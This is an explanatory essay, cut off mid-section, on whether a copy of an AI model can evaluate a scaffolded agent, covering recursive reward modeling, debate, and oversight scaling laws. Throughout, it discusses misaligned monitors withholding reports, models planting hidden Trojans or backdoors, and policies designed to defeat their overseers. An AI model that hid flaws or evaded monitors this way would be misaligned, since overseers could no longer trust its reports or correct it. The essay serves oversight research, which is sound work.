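# Model Weights and System Capability: When Can a Copy of an AI Model Evaluate a Scaffolded Agent?

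## The argument that a copy of a model can evaluate the model

Scalable oversight is the branch of AI safety research on how to evaluate the work of AI systems once people can no longer do it unaided. Most proposals give the human evaluator an AI assistant, which must find faults in the work of a system that may outperform human experts. A natural candidate for the assistant is a second copy of that system's own model. The parity argument for this choice is that a copy is as capable as the original, so it can judge what the original produces. Researchers still build evaluators this way and test what advantage shared weights provide. *Training Language Models for Introspective Oversight* (2026) compares an overseer that has the same weights as the model it watches with larger models that learned from the same data but have their own weights.

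The argument is about models, but evaluators now often need to check a whole system with a model inside it. A model's weights are the trained numbers that define it, and two copies with the same weights give the same output probabilities for the same input. The context is the text and other input the model receives in one call. A scaffold, or harness, is the software that calls the model in a loop, manages its context and connects it to tools and to other model calls. Tools are anything outside the model that it can call, such as a code runner, a search engine or a database. Memory is information that the system stores while working and can read back later, beyond the current context. Inference compute is the computing the system uses while the model works: the tokens (word fragments) it generates, the attempts it samples and the copies it runs in parallel. A configuration is one full choice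 of all these. The policy is the AI system whose work someone wants to evaluate, in the configuration in which it did the work. An evaluator copy is an evaluator that runs on the policy's weights or on weights derived from them.

In a hypothetical case, a company has a coding agent migrate its payment database to a new system. The agent works for nine hours, makes 400 tool calls, runs 12 copies of its model in parallel, and keeps a notes file on what it finds in the old database. It then submits a code change. In a single call, the company shows only the code change to a model with the same weights and asks whether it is safe to deploy.

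### Why people want AI help in evaluation

Developers commonly train language models with reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people compare a model's outputs and training pushes the model towards the kind they prefer. This depends on people being able to tell good output from bad. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan et al., 2025), Google DeepMind's plan for very capable AI, gives two examples where this is hard. One is judging a move by AlphaGo, the program that beat the world's best Go players. The other is a legal contract of several thousand pages, which expert lawyers would need a very long time to check against what the client wanted. A second AI trained to look for flaws could point to a few lines that a person could judge quickly.

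The lawyers are able to assess the contract but don't have enough time. Speed and volume are a separate reason for wanting help, and may be the more pressing one for agents. A good engineer could follow any single step of the database migration, but following nine hours of work by 12 copies would be much harder. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes human oversight as the bottleneck that appears when agents improve, and still lists recursive reward modeling, a scheme from 2018, among the remedies.

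### Recursive reward modeling

Leike, Krueger and colleagues proposed the scheme at DeepMind in *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018). It builds on ordinary reward modeling, in which a user gives feedback on an agent's behavior. A reward model learns from the feedback what the user wants, and the agent learns by trial and error to score highly on the reward model. The user has to recognize good results but doesn't need to know how to achieve them.

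Some results are too hard for a user to evaluate alone, such as machine code, a corporate network, a folded protein, or the release of a new gene into an ecosystem, where the consequences come late. For these, Leike and colleagues repeat the procedure. In step 1, the user trains an agent A(1) from the user's own feedback. In each later step k, the user trains agent A(k), and the previous agent, A(k−1), helps the user evaluate what A(k) does. A(k−1) can provide background information, summarize large amounts of data, interpret A(k)'s internal workings, or solve smaller problems that the user has separated out. The user still gives the feedback, and the reward model for A(k) learns from it.

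The assistant and the agent do different jobs. In one of the paper's examples, an agent writes a fantasy novel. Without assistants, a user would have to read each novel to the end to grade it. Assistants can summarize the plot, check the spelling, trace how the characters develop and assess the flow of the prose. Each of these jobs is simpler than writing a novel, and most educated people could do them. In another example, an agent runs experiments and writes a research paper, and the assistant checks whether the experiments were done correctly, the text is clear and the result is new.

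For the chain to work, the task of A(k−1) must be simpler and narrower than the task of A(k). Even then, small mistakes by one assistant might grow into larger mistakes in the next agent, and Leike and colleagues leave open whether training can dampen them. The user also has to divide the evaluation into parts without forgetting one. If nobody checks some aspect of the result, the new agent may push that aspect in any direction.

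A formula from the paper shows what the assistant has to do in this scheme. In plain reward modeling, the agent proposes a behavior x and the user checks whether x passes a test. This is written ∃x. φ(x), meaning "there is an x that passes". With one assistant, the formula becomes ∃x ∀y. φ(x, y). The agent proposes x, the assistant responds with y, such as an alleged flaw, and the user judges x given y. The symbol ∀ means "for all", so x has to pass for every possible response. A real assistant gives only one response or a few, so to match the formula it would have to find the decisive flaw whenever there is one. The parity argument is meant to settle how capable an assistant must be to come close to that.

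### The parity argument

Put together from its parts, the argument runs as follows:

1. The evaluation assistant comes from the same model as the policy.
2. So the assistant is as capable as the policy.
3. Evaluating a piece of work is easier than producing it.
4. So a human with the assistant can keep up with the policy, however good the model becomes.

The argument is appealing because the evaluator never falls behind the model it evaluates. When a developer trains a better model, the evaluating assistant uses that model too, so nobody has to build a separate, more capable evaluator. If checking a result takes far less ability than producing it, even an assistant somewhat weaker than the policy would be good enough.

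The inference from "same model" to "as capable" needs care. In the database case, the company can truthfully say that the agent and evaluator are the same model but not that they are the same system, and "capable" may refer to either the model or the system, among other things. The argument also covers only ability. A copy that could find a flaw might not report it, and Shah and colleagues warn that a misaligned monitor could choose not to report a bad action.

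The human does not automatically add much either. *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025) calls the experimental results on AI-assisted evaluation promising but mixed. CriticGPT, an OpenAI model that writes critiques of code, outperformed individual humans, but humans who worked with it did no better than CriticGPT alone. If that pattern is common, the conclusion about assisted humans depends almost entirely on how good the assistant is.

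### Is evaluating easier than producing?

Leike (2022) argues for this premise at length in *Why I'm optimistic about our alignment approach*. The post defends OpenAI's plan at the time, in which AI systems would do research on alignment (making AI systems act as people intend) and humans with AI assistants would evaluate the research. If evaluation is easier than generation, Leike writes, "assisted humans have an advantage over similarly smart AI generators". Recursive reward modeling has to work only long enough to supervise a good deal of alignment research, and Leike does not expect it to work forever.

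The clearest support for this argument is mathematical. Most computer scientists believe that P does not equal NP, which would mean that for a large class of problems, solutions are quick to check but slow to find. For example, nobody knows a fast general method for finding a round trip through a network that visits every point exactly once, but anybody can check a proposed route by following it.

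Leike also gives everyday examples. Spectators can tell who is winning a football match they could never play in, buyers can compare smartphones they could not build, and employers judge their staff with far less effort than the staff put into the work. Several of these evaluators have help that the post does not emphasize. A football crowd has a scoreboard. People who watch the strategy game StarCraft have an easier job than the players partly because they usually see both armies, while each player sees only what their own units can see.

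Peer review comes closest to the situation in the parity argument, because authors and reviewers are much the same people. Leike estimates that a paper for NeurIPS, a large machine learning conference, takes more than 1,000 hours to write, while four reviews take about 12 hours in total. When the conference sent papers to two separate committees, they agreed on acceptance or rejection 77% of the time, and on accepting the top-rated papers 94% of the time. Much of the 77% agreement could be due to chance, because NeurIPS accepts roughly a quarter of its submissions, and two committees that each picked a quarter at random would agree on 62.5% of them. Two committees can also agree because they overlooked the same error. Still, the reviewers clearly learned something about the papers' quality with about a hundredth of the effort of writing them.

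Leike also gives counterexamples. Writing your own signature is easier than telling whether a squiggle is your signature. Encrypting a picture of a dog is easy, but telling whether a string of data is an encrypted picture of a dog is very hard. Buyers of nutritional supplements can't tell whether the pills contain what the label promises, because testing them takes a laboratory. In the last case the difficulty depends on equipment, since the same buyer with a good laboratory would find the evaluation routine.

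Yes-or-no questions are another exception, as Leike and colleagues noted in 2018, because checking a bare "no" may require working out the answer from scratch. They argue that the premise holds again once the user asks for an explanation, since checking an explanation is typically easier than finding one. But some systems may be unable to explain their answers. Leike's 2022 post describes a hypothetical AI that predicts biological processes in detail and can design a new drug, but can't explain how the drug works. Even with similarly capable assistance, people could not tell whether the drug was safe without trying it on patients, and trials would miss side effects that act very slowly.

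The premise that evaluating is easier than producing is weakest when the producer wants the evaluator to fail. Someone who controls only the randomness used in training a model can plant a backdoor in it, and an evaluator who doesn't know about this technique will read the training code and find nothing wrong. Leike also leaves open whether code is easier to evaluate than to write when the evaluator isn't allowed to run it. So the premise is true for many tasks and false for others, and for some it depends on what the evaluator has available.

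### Who claimed that the copy is as capable

When Leike and colleagues described recursive reward modeling in 2018, they expected agents trained on simpler tasks in narrower domains to help train a more capable agent, not an equal one. They added that all the agents might in practice share parameters, or even be copies of one agent in different roles. This describes a possible way to train the agents and implies nothing about whether the copies would be equally good at their different jobs.

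Later writers moved the scheme closer to parity between the overseer and the model. *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* (Hubinger, 2020) recast it as a single model at successive points in its training, with each version helping the human judge the next, though a footnote allows for completely different models. The paper also discusses imitative amplification, in which a model learns to imitate a human who can consult the model. Hubinger wrote that the overseer in this proposal is "always at least as strong" as whatever the model learned to imitate, but cautioned that the model might become stronger than the targets it imitates, and that a deceptive model might hide its deception even from a stronger overseer.

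Paul Christiano of the Alignment Research Center argued for parity in ability between a planning AI and its supervisor in a December 2022 written debate with Gabriel Alfour of Conjecture, published as *Christiano (ARC) and GA (Conjecture) Discuss Alignment Cruxes*. Alfour imagined a planner that learns to plan years ahead while its supervisor can judge plans only a day ahead. Christiano asked how the planner would gain this ability and offered to explain, for any answer, why the supervisor would gain it too. Christiano's supervisor is "a head on the same model", meaning a second output attached to the planning network, so training shapes the shared network for both jobs. The stated goal is for the supervisor's answers to be at least as correct as the planner's implicit beliefs.

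Christiano expected this because training could always produce a supervisor that reports what the planner implicitly believes, and would produce a different one only if it scored better. This reasoning requires the supervisor and the planner to share data as well as weights, so Christiano let the supervisor see everything the planner sees from the environment, including the result of every calculation the planner hands to a calculator. Christiano noted that this departs from Leike's plan. It also differs from the database case, where the evaluator has the agent's weights but sees nothing that the 400 tool calls returned.

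Leike put forward a version of the argument half a year later, in the podcast interview AXRP's *Superalignment with Jan Leike* (2023). He argued that if a model hid a Trojan, a piece of secretly harmful code, in a program it wrote, it would know about the Trojan, and another copy of the model would "presumably" mention it in a critique. Leike ties this to a measurement called the discriminator-critique gap. Researchers take pairs of answers, one of them with a deliberate flaw, and train the model to tell the two apart. They also ask it for written critiques and count how often these mention the flaw. If the model can pick out flawed answers but seldom mentions the flaws, it is failing to report problems it can detect. A small gap suggests that the evaluating copy will report flaws it can detect, but it is weaker evidence that the copy will report the Trojan, because that copy has to discover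 the Trojan from the code, while the copy that planted it has the planting in its context.

By 2025, a large laboratory's plans included this idea. Shah and colleagues want to use "the AI systems themselves" to bring out the reasons behind an output. One method, known as debate, has two copies of a model point out flaws in each other's work to a human judge. The researchers hope that if one copy slips in a subtle flaw, the other will find and explain it.

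How much the difference between a model and a system matters depends on the policy. *Why I'm optimistic about our alignment approach* describes an automated alignment researcher, whose work humans would evaluate, that would not need persistent memory or much agency. It would not pursue goals over long periods, connect to the internet or run arbitrary code, and the information it needed for its task would fit in a moderately sized context. Such a policy is little more than a model answering a prompt, so a second copy with the same prompt would be nearly identical to it. The database agent, by contrast, has persistent memory and tools, and works for long periods. Leike's later post *Alignment is not solved*, from January 2026, says that reinforcement learning has become "a much bigger deal" since 2022, and recalls the worry that it would make models agentic and deceptive.

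Alfour had raised the difficulty in the 2022 debate. A system that interacts with the world can find new methods and use them without storing them in its weights. Alfour worried that whatever makes the predictions and takes the actions "progressively becomes bigger" than the trained model, until the model's implicit beliefs no longer matter much. Christiano replied that this could move the problem without explaining it. If an AI is hard to align because it will build or join a larger system that is hard to align, someone still has to say what makes the larger system hard to align. Christiano did consider it part of the job to look for concrete ways in which tools in the environment complicate alignment. Both agreed that, in principle, one model with a workspace as simple as pencil and paper can do kinds of thinking that do not take place inside the model.

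## What "the same capability" can mean

If pencil and paper can extend what a model does, a claim about what the model can do is incomplete until it specifies them. Some notation helps to keep track of this. Let w be the weights, and let z, the setup, be everything else in the configuration. Let D be a distribution of tasks, meaning a collection of possible tasks with a probability for each, and let S be a score between 0 and 1 for how well the system did. Then

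C(w, z, D) = E[S(q, y)]

where q is a task drawn from D, y is what a system with weights w and setup z produces for q, and E is the average over many such draws. Capability in this sense is an expected score, and it belongs to a combination of weights, setup and tasks.

Researchers who need a precise definition write something similar. *The Master Key Hypothesis* (2026) defines a capability as behavior that a metric can measure, and counts it as present if the average score over a range of queries and prompts stays clearly above a baseline and survives small changes of wording. The definition includes a symbol for the prompt but none for tools, memory or inference compute. *Where MLLMs Fail and Why* (2026), on models that process images as well as text, distinguishes three capabilities of one model on the same task. Many tasks have prerequisites, such as reading the heights of two bars in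 a chart to tell which is taller. The model's "natural capability" is its success rate without help on the prerequisites, its "intrinsic capability" is the rate when researchers supply the correct answers to them, and its "resilience capability" is the rate when they supply wrong ones.

These distinctions apply to evaluators too. Suppose the database agent submits its code change with a note that every test passed. The evaluator then has a correct prerequisite if the note is true and a corrupted one if it is false. The same weights may do well in one case and badly in the other.

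### Four readings

With this notation, the claim that an evaluator is "as capable" as a policy can have at least four meanings:

- Same weights: both systems run on the same w.
- Same score in the same setup: given the same z and the same D, both reach the same C.
- Same capability ceiling: the best score that the weights reach over all setups someone could build is the same for both.
- Adequate in both jobs: the policy does its work well enough in its own setup, z_P, and the evaluator judges that work well enough in its own setup, z_E.

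A human who relies on the evaluator needs adequacy in both jobs, though this is hardly a kind of sameness. It involves two distributions of tasks. D_work contains the tasks that people give the policy, such as migrating a database. D_check contains the tasks of finding what is wrong with the results the policy hands in.

Two models with identical weights get the same score in any setup they share, so they also have the same ceiling. Different models can also tie on a benchmark, but that tie may disappear in another setup. Gundlach, Brown and colleagues found that changing the scaffold reorders the ranking of models on most of the benchmarks they examined. Identical weights still don't guarantee that a model is adequate as both policy and evaluator, because the two jobs have different setups and different tasks.

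The parity argument starts from identical weights and concludes that a human can rely on the evaluator. To get from the policy's score at its work to the evaluator's score at checking, it has to cross two gaps:

C(w, z_E, D_check) − C(w, z_P, D_work) = [C(w, z_P, D_check) − C(w, z_P, D_work)] + [C(w, z_E, D_check) − C(w, z_P, D_check)]

The difference in the first pair of brackets comes from changing the job while keeping the setup fixed, and it is positive if evaluating is easier than producing. The second comes from changing the setup for the same job. No premise of the parity argument covers this second difference, which will usually be negative when the evaluator has fewer resources than the policy.

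The following scores are invented. They all belong to one set of weights, and the flawed migrations are ones that the nine-hour agent submitted.

| Setup | Produces a sound migration | Finds the flaw in a flawed migration |
|---|---|---|
| One call, no tools | 5% | 20% |
| One copy, code runner, one hour | 40% | 55% |
| 12 copies, all tools, notes file, nine hours | 80% | 90% |

In every row, finding the flaw is easier than producing a sound migration, so the premise about evaluation holds. The agent and the evaluator have the same weights, would score the same in the same setup, and have the same ceiling. But the company runs the agent with the setup in the bottom row and the evaluator with the one in the top row. Out of 100 migrations, the agent gets 80 right. The evaluator finds the flaw in 4 of the other 20, so the company deploys 16 flawed migrations if nobody else notices. With the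 agent's setup, the evaluator would have found 18 of the 20. Switching from producing migrations to checking them therefore raises the success rate from 80% to 90%, but switching to the evaluator's setup lowers it to 20%.

If most flaws were visible in the code itself, the top right cell might be 88%, and a single call would be an adequate evaluator. So the table shows only that the conclusion doesn't follow from the premises. The size of the setup's effect has to be measured.

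The policy's setup also affects D_check. An agent that runs tests will correct the errors they catch, so the errors left in its final submission are the ones they missed. If the company gives the agent better tests, the evaluator may find a smaller share of the remaining errors than before, even though its own weights and setup haven't changed. The total number of errors could still fall, which is a good reason to give agents tests, but the evaluator's old score no longer applies.

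### Ability and the conditions for using it

In everyday talk, ability usually means the most someone could do under the right conditions. A pianist on a train is still able to play the piano in this sense. Philosophers call this a generic ability and distinguish it from the specific ability to play here and now, which the pianist lacks without a piano. Linguists and cognitive scientists, following Noam Chomsky, make a related distinction between competence, what someone's mind equips them to do, and performance, what they manage to do on a particular occasion.

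A common way to apply this to language models identifies the model with the function its weights compute and treats everything else, including the prompt, the method of sampling words and the scaffold, as background conditions. On this view, a model can do a task if it does the task reliably under at least one set of background conditions. A better prompt therefore changes the model's performance but not its ability.

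This definition credits a model with too much when it succeeds by coincidence. An evaluator that approves every short code change and rejects every long one will score well wherever short changes happen to be the safe ones, but it isn't detecting flaws. According to the conditional analysis of ability, which goes back at least to the philosopher G. E. Moore, someone is able to do a thing if they would do it if they tried. It is debatable whether a language model tries to do anything, but researchers can alter the input to test whether its output is best explained as an attempt at the task. The verdict should change if they insert a flaw into a sound code change, but not if they only rename some variables. The evaluator that goes by length fails both tests if the flaw adds no lines and the new names add many.

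Even with this addition, the definition requires only that attempts reliably succeed under some background conditions. The company's single-call evaluator therefore counts as able to find the flaw, because the same weights would find it in the agent's setup. The company can correctly say that the evaluator has this ability, in the same sense that the passenger is able to play the piano.

The boundary between a model and its background conditions is partly a convention. One could count whatever stays fixed across all evaluations as part of the model. An elaborate scaffold would then create a new model, so the nine-hour agent and the single-call evaluator would be different models, and the parity argument's first premise, that both come from the same model, would be false. If "model" means the weights, that premise is true, and the problem is the claim that the evaluator is as capable as the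 agent. The choice of definition doesn't change how many flaws the evaluator finds.

Sharkey, Ní Ghuidhir and colleagues, in *A Causal Framework for AI Regulation and Auditing*, worked out a vocabulary for auditors who need to know what an AI system could do in the world. Their central term is affordances, the resources and opportunities for influencing the world that a system has available, such as internet access. They define three kinds of capability by how the system stands to its affordances:

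- Absolute capabilities are everything a system could do given any hypothetical set of affordances. A chatbot that sits in cold storage is still absolutely capable of chatting.
- Contextual capabilities are what it could do right now with the affordances it has. A system with no internet connection is not contextually capable of browsing the web.
- Reachable capabilities also include what it could do with affordances it can obtain from where it is. Sharkey and colleagues give the example of a system that can't add two six-digit numbers but can browse the web, where it could find a calculator.

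An evaluator with the same weights but no browser could not check that sum. It has the same absolute capabilities as the system with the browser, but addition is not one of its reachable capabilities. The single-call evaluator in the database case is limited in the same way. An evaluator that could run commands on the company's machines might look for the tests and run them, so its reachable capabilities would be closer to the agent's.

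Sharkey and colleagues, however, classify scaffolding in two ways. They list scaffolding prompts among the parameters that make up an AI system, along with system prompts and lookup databases, because these strongly influence what the system can do. They also list scaffolding among the affordances available to a system, and by their definitions, adding affordances doesn't change a system's absolute capabilities. So if the agent's scaffold is an affordance, the agent and the evaluator have equal absolute capabilities, but if it is part of the system, they are two systems whose absolute capabilities may differ.

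### Model elicitation in the EU Code of Practice

Regulators need to answer the same question, because a law about a model's capabilities has to specify which setup counts. In the EU's voluntary *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, the Safety and Security chapter (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) covers the most advanced models. Signatories can use the Code to show that they comply with the AI Act, and they include Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, according to the European Commission's web page *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*. In September 2026, that page still offered the text of July 10, 2025. The wording matters more now than when it came out, because the EU's AI Office received its enforcement powers on August 2, 2026 and sent its first formal requests to model providers three weeks later (Mätzler, *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's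 first requests for information*).

The chapter's opening recitals limit its scope to models and exclude AI systems. They add, however, that providers should take into account the system architecture, the surrounding software and the computing resources available at inference time, as far as they can reasonably foresee them. The glossary counts versions "with access to different tools" as versions of one model. The lists of risk sources put the capability to use tools under model capabilities and access to tools under affordances.

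The Code uses "model elicitation" for technical work that enhances a model's capabilities so that a measurement captures the full range "that can likely be attained". Signatories must use at least state-of-the-art techniques, such as fine-tuning, prompt engineering, and adjustments to test-time compute (also called inference compute), rate limits, scaffolding and tools. Appendix 3.2 sets two minimum standards. Signatories must match the elicitation abilities of the people who might misuse the model in the relevant risk scenario. They must also match the expected use context, "e.g. equivalent scaffolding and/or tool access", based on what they know of products planned for the model or already using similar models.

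Both standards refer to particular people with particular resources, which makes them more practical than a maximum over every imaginable setup. Outsiders can also check developers' reports against them. For example, the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) compares what eight AI developers report with the wording of Appendix 3.2. It records practices such as flexible token limits in cybersecurity tests and "pass@5" results, which count a task as solved if any of five attempts succeeds.

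An AI evaluator that a company relies on for safety would probably fall under a different provision, Appendix 3.3, which covers safety mitigations. Signatories have to assess how far their mitigations work as planned, including under adversarial pressure, and how far someone has circumvented them. A company that followed both appendices would measure the policy with strong elicitation and the evaluator as deployed. Both choices are cautious, because overestimating a policy leads to unnecessary precautions, while overestimating an evaluator leads people to trust work that nobody has properly checked. The parity argument uses a single estimate of capability for both.

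### One number per model

Sharkey and colleagues note that capability has many dimensions, and that calling one general system "more capable" than another relies on an intuition that it has learned almost everything the other has, and more. *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (Engels, Baek and colleagues, 2025) quantifies that intuition by giving each AI model a general Elo, a rating like those used in chess. It uses this rating to predict how well the model will do in games between a Guard, which oversees, and a Houdini, which tries to thwart the oversight.

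For each game, a model has one rating as Guard, E_G, and another as Houdini, E_H. The Guard's chance of winning is

p = 1 / (1 + 10^((E_H − E_G)/400))

so equal ratings give 50%. Each rating depends on the model's general Elo in three stages. It stays flat until the model is intelligent enough to play at all, then rises in a straight line, and becomes flat again once further intelligence no longer helps. In a first test, language models wrote programs for a simple counting game, and the programs played each other. As a stand-in for general intelligence, Engels and colleagues used ratings from Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote on which of two models gave the better answer. The results had the predicted shape, with some deviations among the weaker models.

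Giving each model a single number lets researchers calculate how often oversight would succeed, which a list of separate abilities would leave vague. In one calculation, a trusted model oversees a slightly stronger one, which then oversees the next in a chain. For a total gap of 400 general Elo points, the chain succeeds 51.7% of the time in a debate game, where the Guard is the judge, and 10.0% of the time when the Guard has to spot a backdoor that the Houdini hid in a program.

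Even in this simple model, a Guard and a Houdini with equal general intelligence aren't necessarily evenly matched, because their ratings can rise at different speeds. In the backdoor game, the Guard starts with the higher rating, but the Houdini's rating rises faster. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a Guard starts 200 points ahead of a Houdini with the same general Elo, and that the Houdini gains half a point more for each point of general Elo. After both have improved by 800 points of general Elo, the Houdini is 200 points ahead and the Guard's chance of winning has fallen from 76% to 24%, even though their general Elo has stayed equal. An evaluator made from the latest model therefore falls behind in this example, although part of the parity argument's appeal was that it never would. In debate, it would improve relative to the Houdini, because the Guard's rating rises while the Houdini's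 stays level.

The steep line for Houdinis in the backdoor game should be interpreted with some caution. Engels and colleagues found that smarter models produced more working backdoors, but that these were no better at deceiving the Guard than working backdoors from weaker models. A company worried about hidden flaws would care more about this second result.

The general Elo does not include the setup as a variable. Part of the setup is built into the ratings, because every game fixes what each side sees. In the backdoor game, for example, the researchers remove all comments from the program before the Guard inspects it. Anyone who gave the Houdini nine hours, a code runner and 12 copies would have to play the games again and fit new lines. In their theory of chains, Engels and colleagues also assume that the Houdini has the higher general Elo, since otherwise a trusted and stronger Guard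 is already available and oversight is unnecessary. The database company's Guard has exactly the same general Elo as the agent, yet the company still deploys flawed migrations.

### The ceiling as a defense

A defender of the parity argument could accept all this and still argue that two copies have the same maximum capability, because tools and scaffolds only bring out what the weights make possible. The evaluator could then in principle find any flaw that the policy could find, and getting it to do so would be an engineering problem.

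This is correct about potential, which is useful to know. *The Master Key Hypothesis* separates latent capabilities, which the right prompt or a direct intervention in the model's internals can bring out, from absent ones, which require further training. If the company's evaluator finds 20% of flaws but could find up to 90%, the company should spend money on the evaluator's setup. If it could find at most 25%, the company needs another model.

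But the human receives a critique from the evaluator as it runs, and a system that reaches the ceiling may not exist. There is also little reason to expect companies to bring evaluators as close to the ceiling as they bring policies. A company earns money when its agent completes a migration, so it has an incentive to keep improving the agent's scaffold, while the evaluator is an expense. The best setup for acting may also be a poor one for evaluating, and vice versa. Gundlach and colleagues recommend that leaderboards fix the scaffold people will actually use if the aim is to predict typical performance, and try several scaffolds and take the best result if the aim is to find the maximum. A company that wants to know whether its evaluator works is trying to predict typical performance, so the first recommendation applies.

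A ceiling over all possible setups is also too high to be informative, because one possible tool is a stronger model. A weak model that can forward each question to a strong one and copy out the reply has a ceiling at least as high as the strong model's score. Nearly every model that can call a tool then has the same high ceiling, so equal ceilings don't distinguish copies from other models. To avoid this, the defender has to restrict the maximum to setups that stay within some limit on computing and use only tools from some list.

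*New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026), a paper on what reinforcement learning adds to a model's reasoning, sorts tasks under a budget of this kind. It sets two thresholds on the probability that a given model solves a task. Tasks below a tiny bound count as practically impossible for the model, and tasks above a higher bound count as reliably solvable, so that lucky guesses do not count as stable capability. The model solves the tasks in between now and then. A flaw that the evaluator mentions in 1% of its reviews falls in this middle range. There is about a 99% chance that at least one of 500 independent reviews would mention it, but someone would then have to pick the right review out of 500. Whether the flaw is below the evaluator's ceiling depends on who does the picking and what resources that takes, so the budget has to cover the picking as well. Once the defender has specified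 the budget, the tools and the way of choosing between answers, the ceiling differs little from a score in a particular setup.

### Giving the evaluator the same scaffold

The other defense is more practical. If the evaluator falls short because its setup is smaller, the company can give it the same setup as the agent, with nine hours, 12 copies, the same tools and its own notes file. In the invented table, this raises the share of flaws the evaluator finds from 20% to 90%.

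Matching the evaluator's scaffold, inference compute, tools and memory to the agent's may well be the right thing to do, but it gives up the parity argument's claim that an evaluator is good enough because of where its weights come from. The evaluator's adequacy would now depend on the other components too, and the company would have to pay for each of them. Checking would then cost about as much as the migration, which would remove the saving that made evaluation attractive, unless the evaluator could manage with less of some component.

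Even with unlimited resources, the company may be unable to reproduce another part of the agent's setup, which is what the agent observed over its 400 tool calls. Those observations depended on the state of the old database and other systems at the time. For example, the agent may have read a table in hour two and overwritten it in hour five, or a payment provider's server may have returned an error once during the night and worked ever since. An evaluator that runs the same scaffold the next morning repeats the procedure but gets different answers from its own 400 calls, because the world has changed, in part through the agent's own actions.

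A recording can preserve some of them. If the company's software stored every tool result outside the agent's control, the evaluator can read that the server returned an error. Christiano's proposed supervisor met this condition because it saw everything the planner saw. But the company has to start recording before the agent starts work, and no one can later recover a result that neither the software nor the agent wrote down. If the only trace of the overwritten table is a line in the agent's notes file, the evaluator has to trust the agent's account of what the table contained.

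## Mathematical results on how much computing an evaluator needs

A company that gives its evaluator the agent's whole setup pays for roughly twice as much computing. Complexity theory, the study of how much time and memory it takes to solve problems, has results on when an evaluator needs less computing than the agent. Since the 1980s, theorists have studied how someone with little computing power can check the work of someone with far more, and since 2018, AI safety researchers have adapted their results to AI systems.

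### Provers, verifiers and oracles

In an interactive proof, a prover with a lot of computing power claims to know the answer to a problem. A verifier, or judge, has much less computing power and doesn't trust the prover, but can ask it questions before accepting or rejecting the answer. The rules of the exchange must ensure that an honest prover with the right answer convinces the verifier (completeness) and that any prover has at most a small chance of convincing it of a wrong answer (soundness). In AI safety, the prover is an AI system and the verifier is a person or a weaker, trusted program.

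Theorists measure the computing a problem needs by how it grows with the length n of the input. A computation takes polynomial time if its number of steps grows no faster than a fixed power of n, such as n³. For n = 100, n³ is a million, while the exponential 2ⁿ has 31 digits. PSPACE is the class of problems that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. Examples include finding perfect play in a game of limited length and simulating a small system for an exponential number of steps. In 1992, Adi Shamir proved that a polynomial-time verifier can check the answer to any PSPACE problem by questioning a single untrusted, all-powerful prover.

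Shamir's proof translates the steps of the computation into algebra, so it needs every step to be fully specified. Many AI tasks contain steps that nobody can specify. Theorists model such a step as a question to an oracle, a source that answers in one step and whose workings nobody can inspect. Human judgment is an example, because a prover can ask people whether a contract clause is fair but can't write their judgment out as equations. Shamir's theorem does not relativize, which means that it fails for some oracles. To check AI work that depends on an oracle, researchers therefore had to add either another prover or a restriction on the computation.

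### Debate between two unlimited debaters

Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018), in *AI safety via debate*, added another prover. Two AI systems, usually called Alice and Bob, each answer the same question, then take turns making short statements. A human judge decides which system made the most useful true statements. One side's gain is the other's loss, so each has a reason to expose the other's errors. Both may give the same answer, so neither has to defend a false one.

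Counting primes shows how this saves the judge work. There are 78,498 primes up to one million. Suppose Alice claims there are 78,500. She must then say how many are in each half of the range, and since her two figures must add up to 78,500, at least one is wrong. Bob points to a half with a wrong figure, Alice splits it again, and after 20 rounds they disagree about a single number. The judge only has to do 20 additions and test that number for primality. For a range up to a 300-digit number, the judge would need about a thousand rounds, but Alice and Bob would have to count more primes than any computer could.

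Irving and colleagues proved that for any PSPACE problem, there is a polynomial-time judge with which debate gives the right answer, provided both debaters have unlimited computing and play optimally. The proof extends the formula for an agent with one assistant, ∃x ∀y. φ(x, y), to ∃x₀ ∀x₁ ∃x₂ and so on, with one quantifier for each turn. Formulas with polynomially many turns cover all of PSPACE. The result also relativizes, so it still holds when the judge can consult human opinion.

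The judge may have to read very little. *Debate is efficient with your time* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) analyzes a version of debate in which Alice writes down the result of every elementary operation in a computation and Bob gives the location of a wrong result. The judge reads the location, Alice's result there and the two values that went into it. For a computation of s operations, this is log₂(s) + 3 bits, or about 23 bits for a million operations.

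In both versions, the judge depends on Bob to find the error. Debate rests on the claim that lying is harder than refuting a lie, which Irving and colleagues call an empirical matter. They describe their comparisons with complexity classes as "analogies only". Two debaters with unlimited computing are equal in a way that no two real systems are, and once their computing is limited, being equal is not enough.

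### Obfuscated arguments

In 2020, Beth Barnes and Paul Christiano described a difficulty that had come up in experiments with debate: a dishonest debater can break a false claim into many parts so that one part must be false, yet neither side can tell which. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2025) illustrates this with a large number x that is the product of two secret primes of, say, 300 digits each. Alice claims that x is prime. Both debaters can quickly find out that this is false by using the Miller–Rabin test, but the test doesn't give them the factors. RSA encryption relies on the fact that nobody knows how to find such factors in a reasonable time on an ordinary computer.

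Alice now splits the numbers up to the square root of x into ten intervals and claims that none of them contains a factor. Nine of these claims are true. Bob has to name the false one, then Alice splits the interval he names into ten, and so on for about 300 rounds. If Bob guesses, he has a one in ten chance of being right each time. After his first wrong guess, the remaining rounds cover an interval that contains no factor, so Alice wins.

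In this example, Bob could make his case by showing the judge the result of the Miller–Rabin test, but the rules of the recursive debate require him to identify a false part of the argument, and messier questions may have no such shortcut. Bob could have the same weights, scaffold and tools as Alice and still lose. Reading Alice's context wouldn't help him, because she doesn't know where the factor is either. In Leike's example of a hidden Trojan, by contrast, the copy that planted it knows its location. A false argument can take polynomial time to produce and exponential time to refute, which reverses the parity argument's premise that evaluating is easier than producing.

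### Writing out the whole argument

One remedy, proposed in *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023), is to require Alice to carry out a specified procedure and write down every step. Bob checks the steps and names one that is wrong, and the judge looks only at that step. "Doubly efficient" means that the honest debater needs only polynomial time and the judge needs much less.

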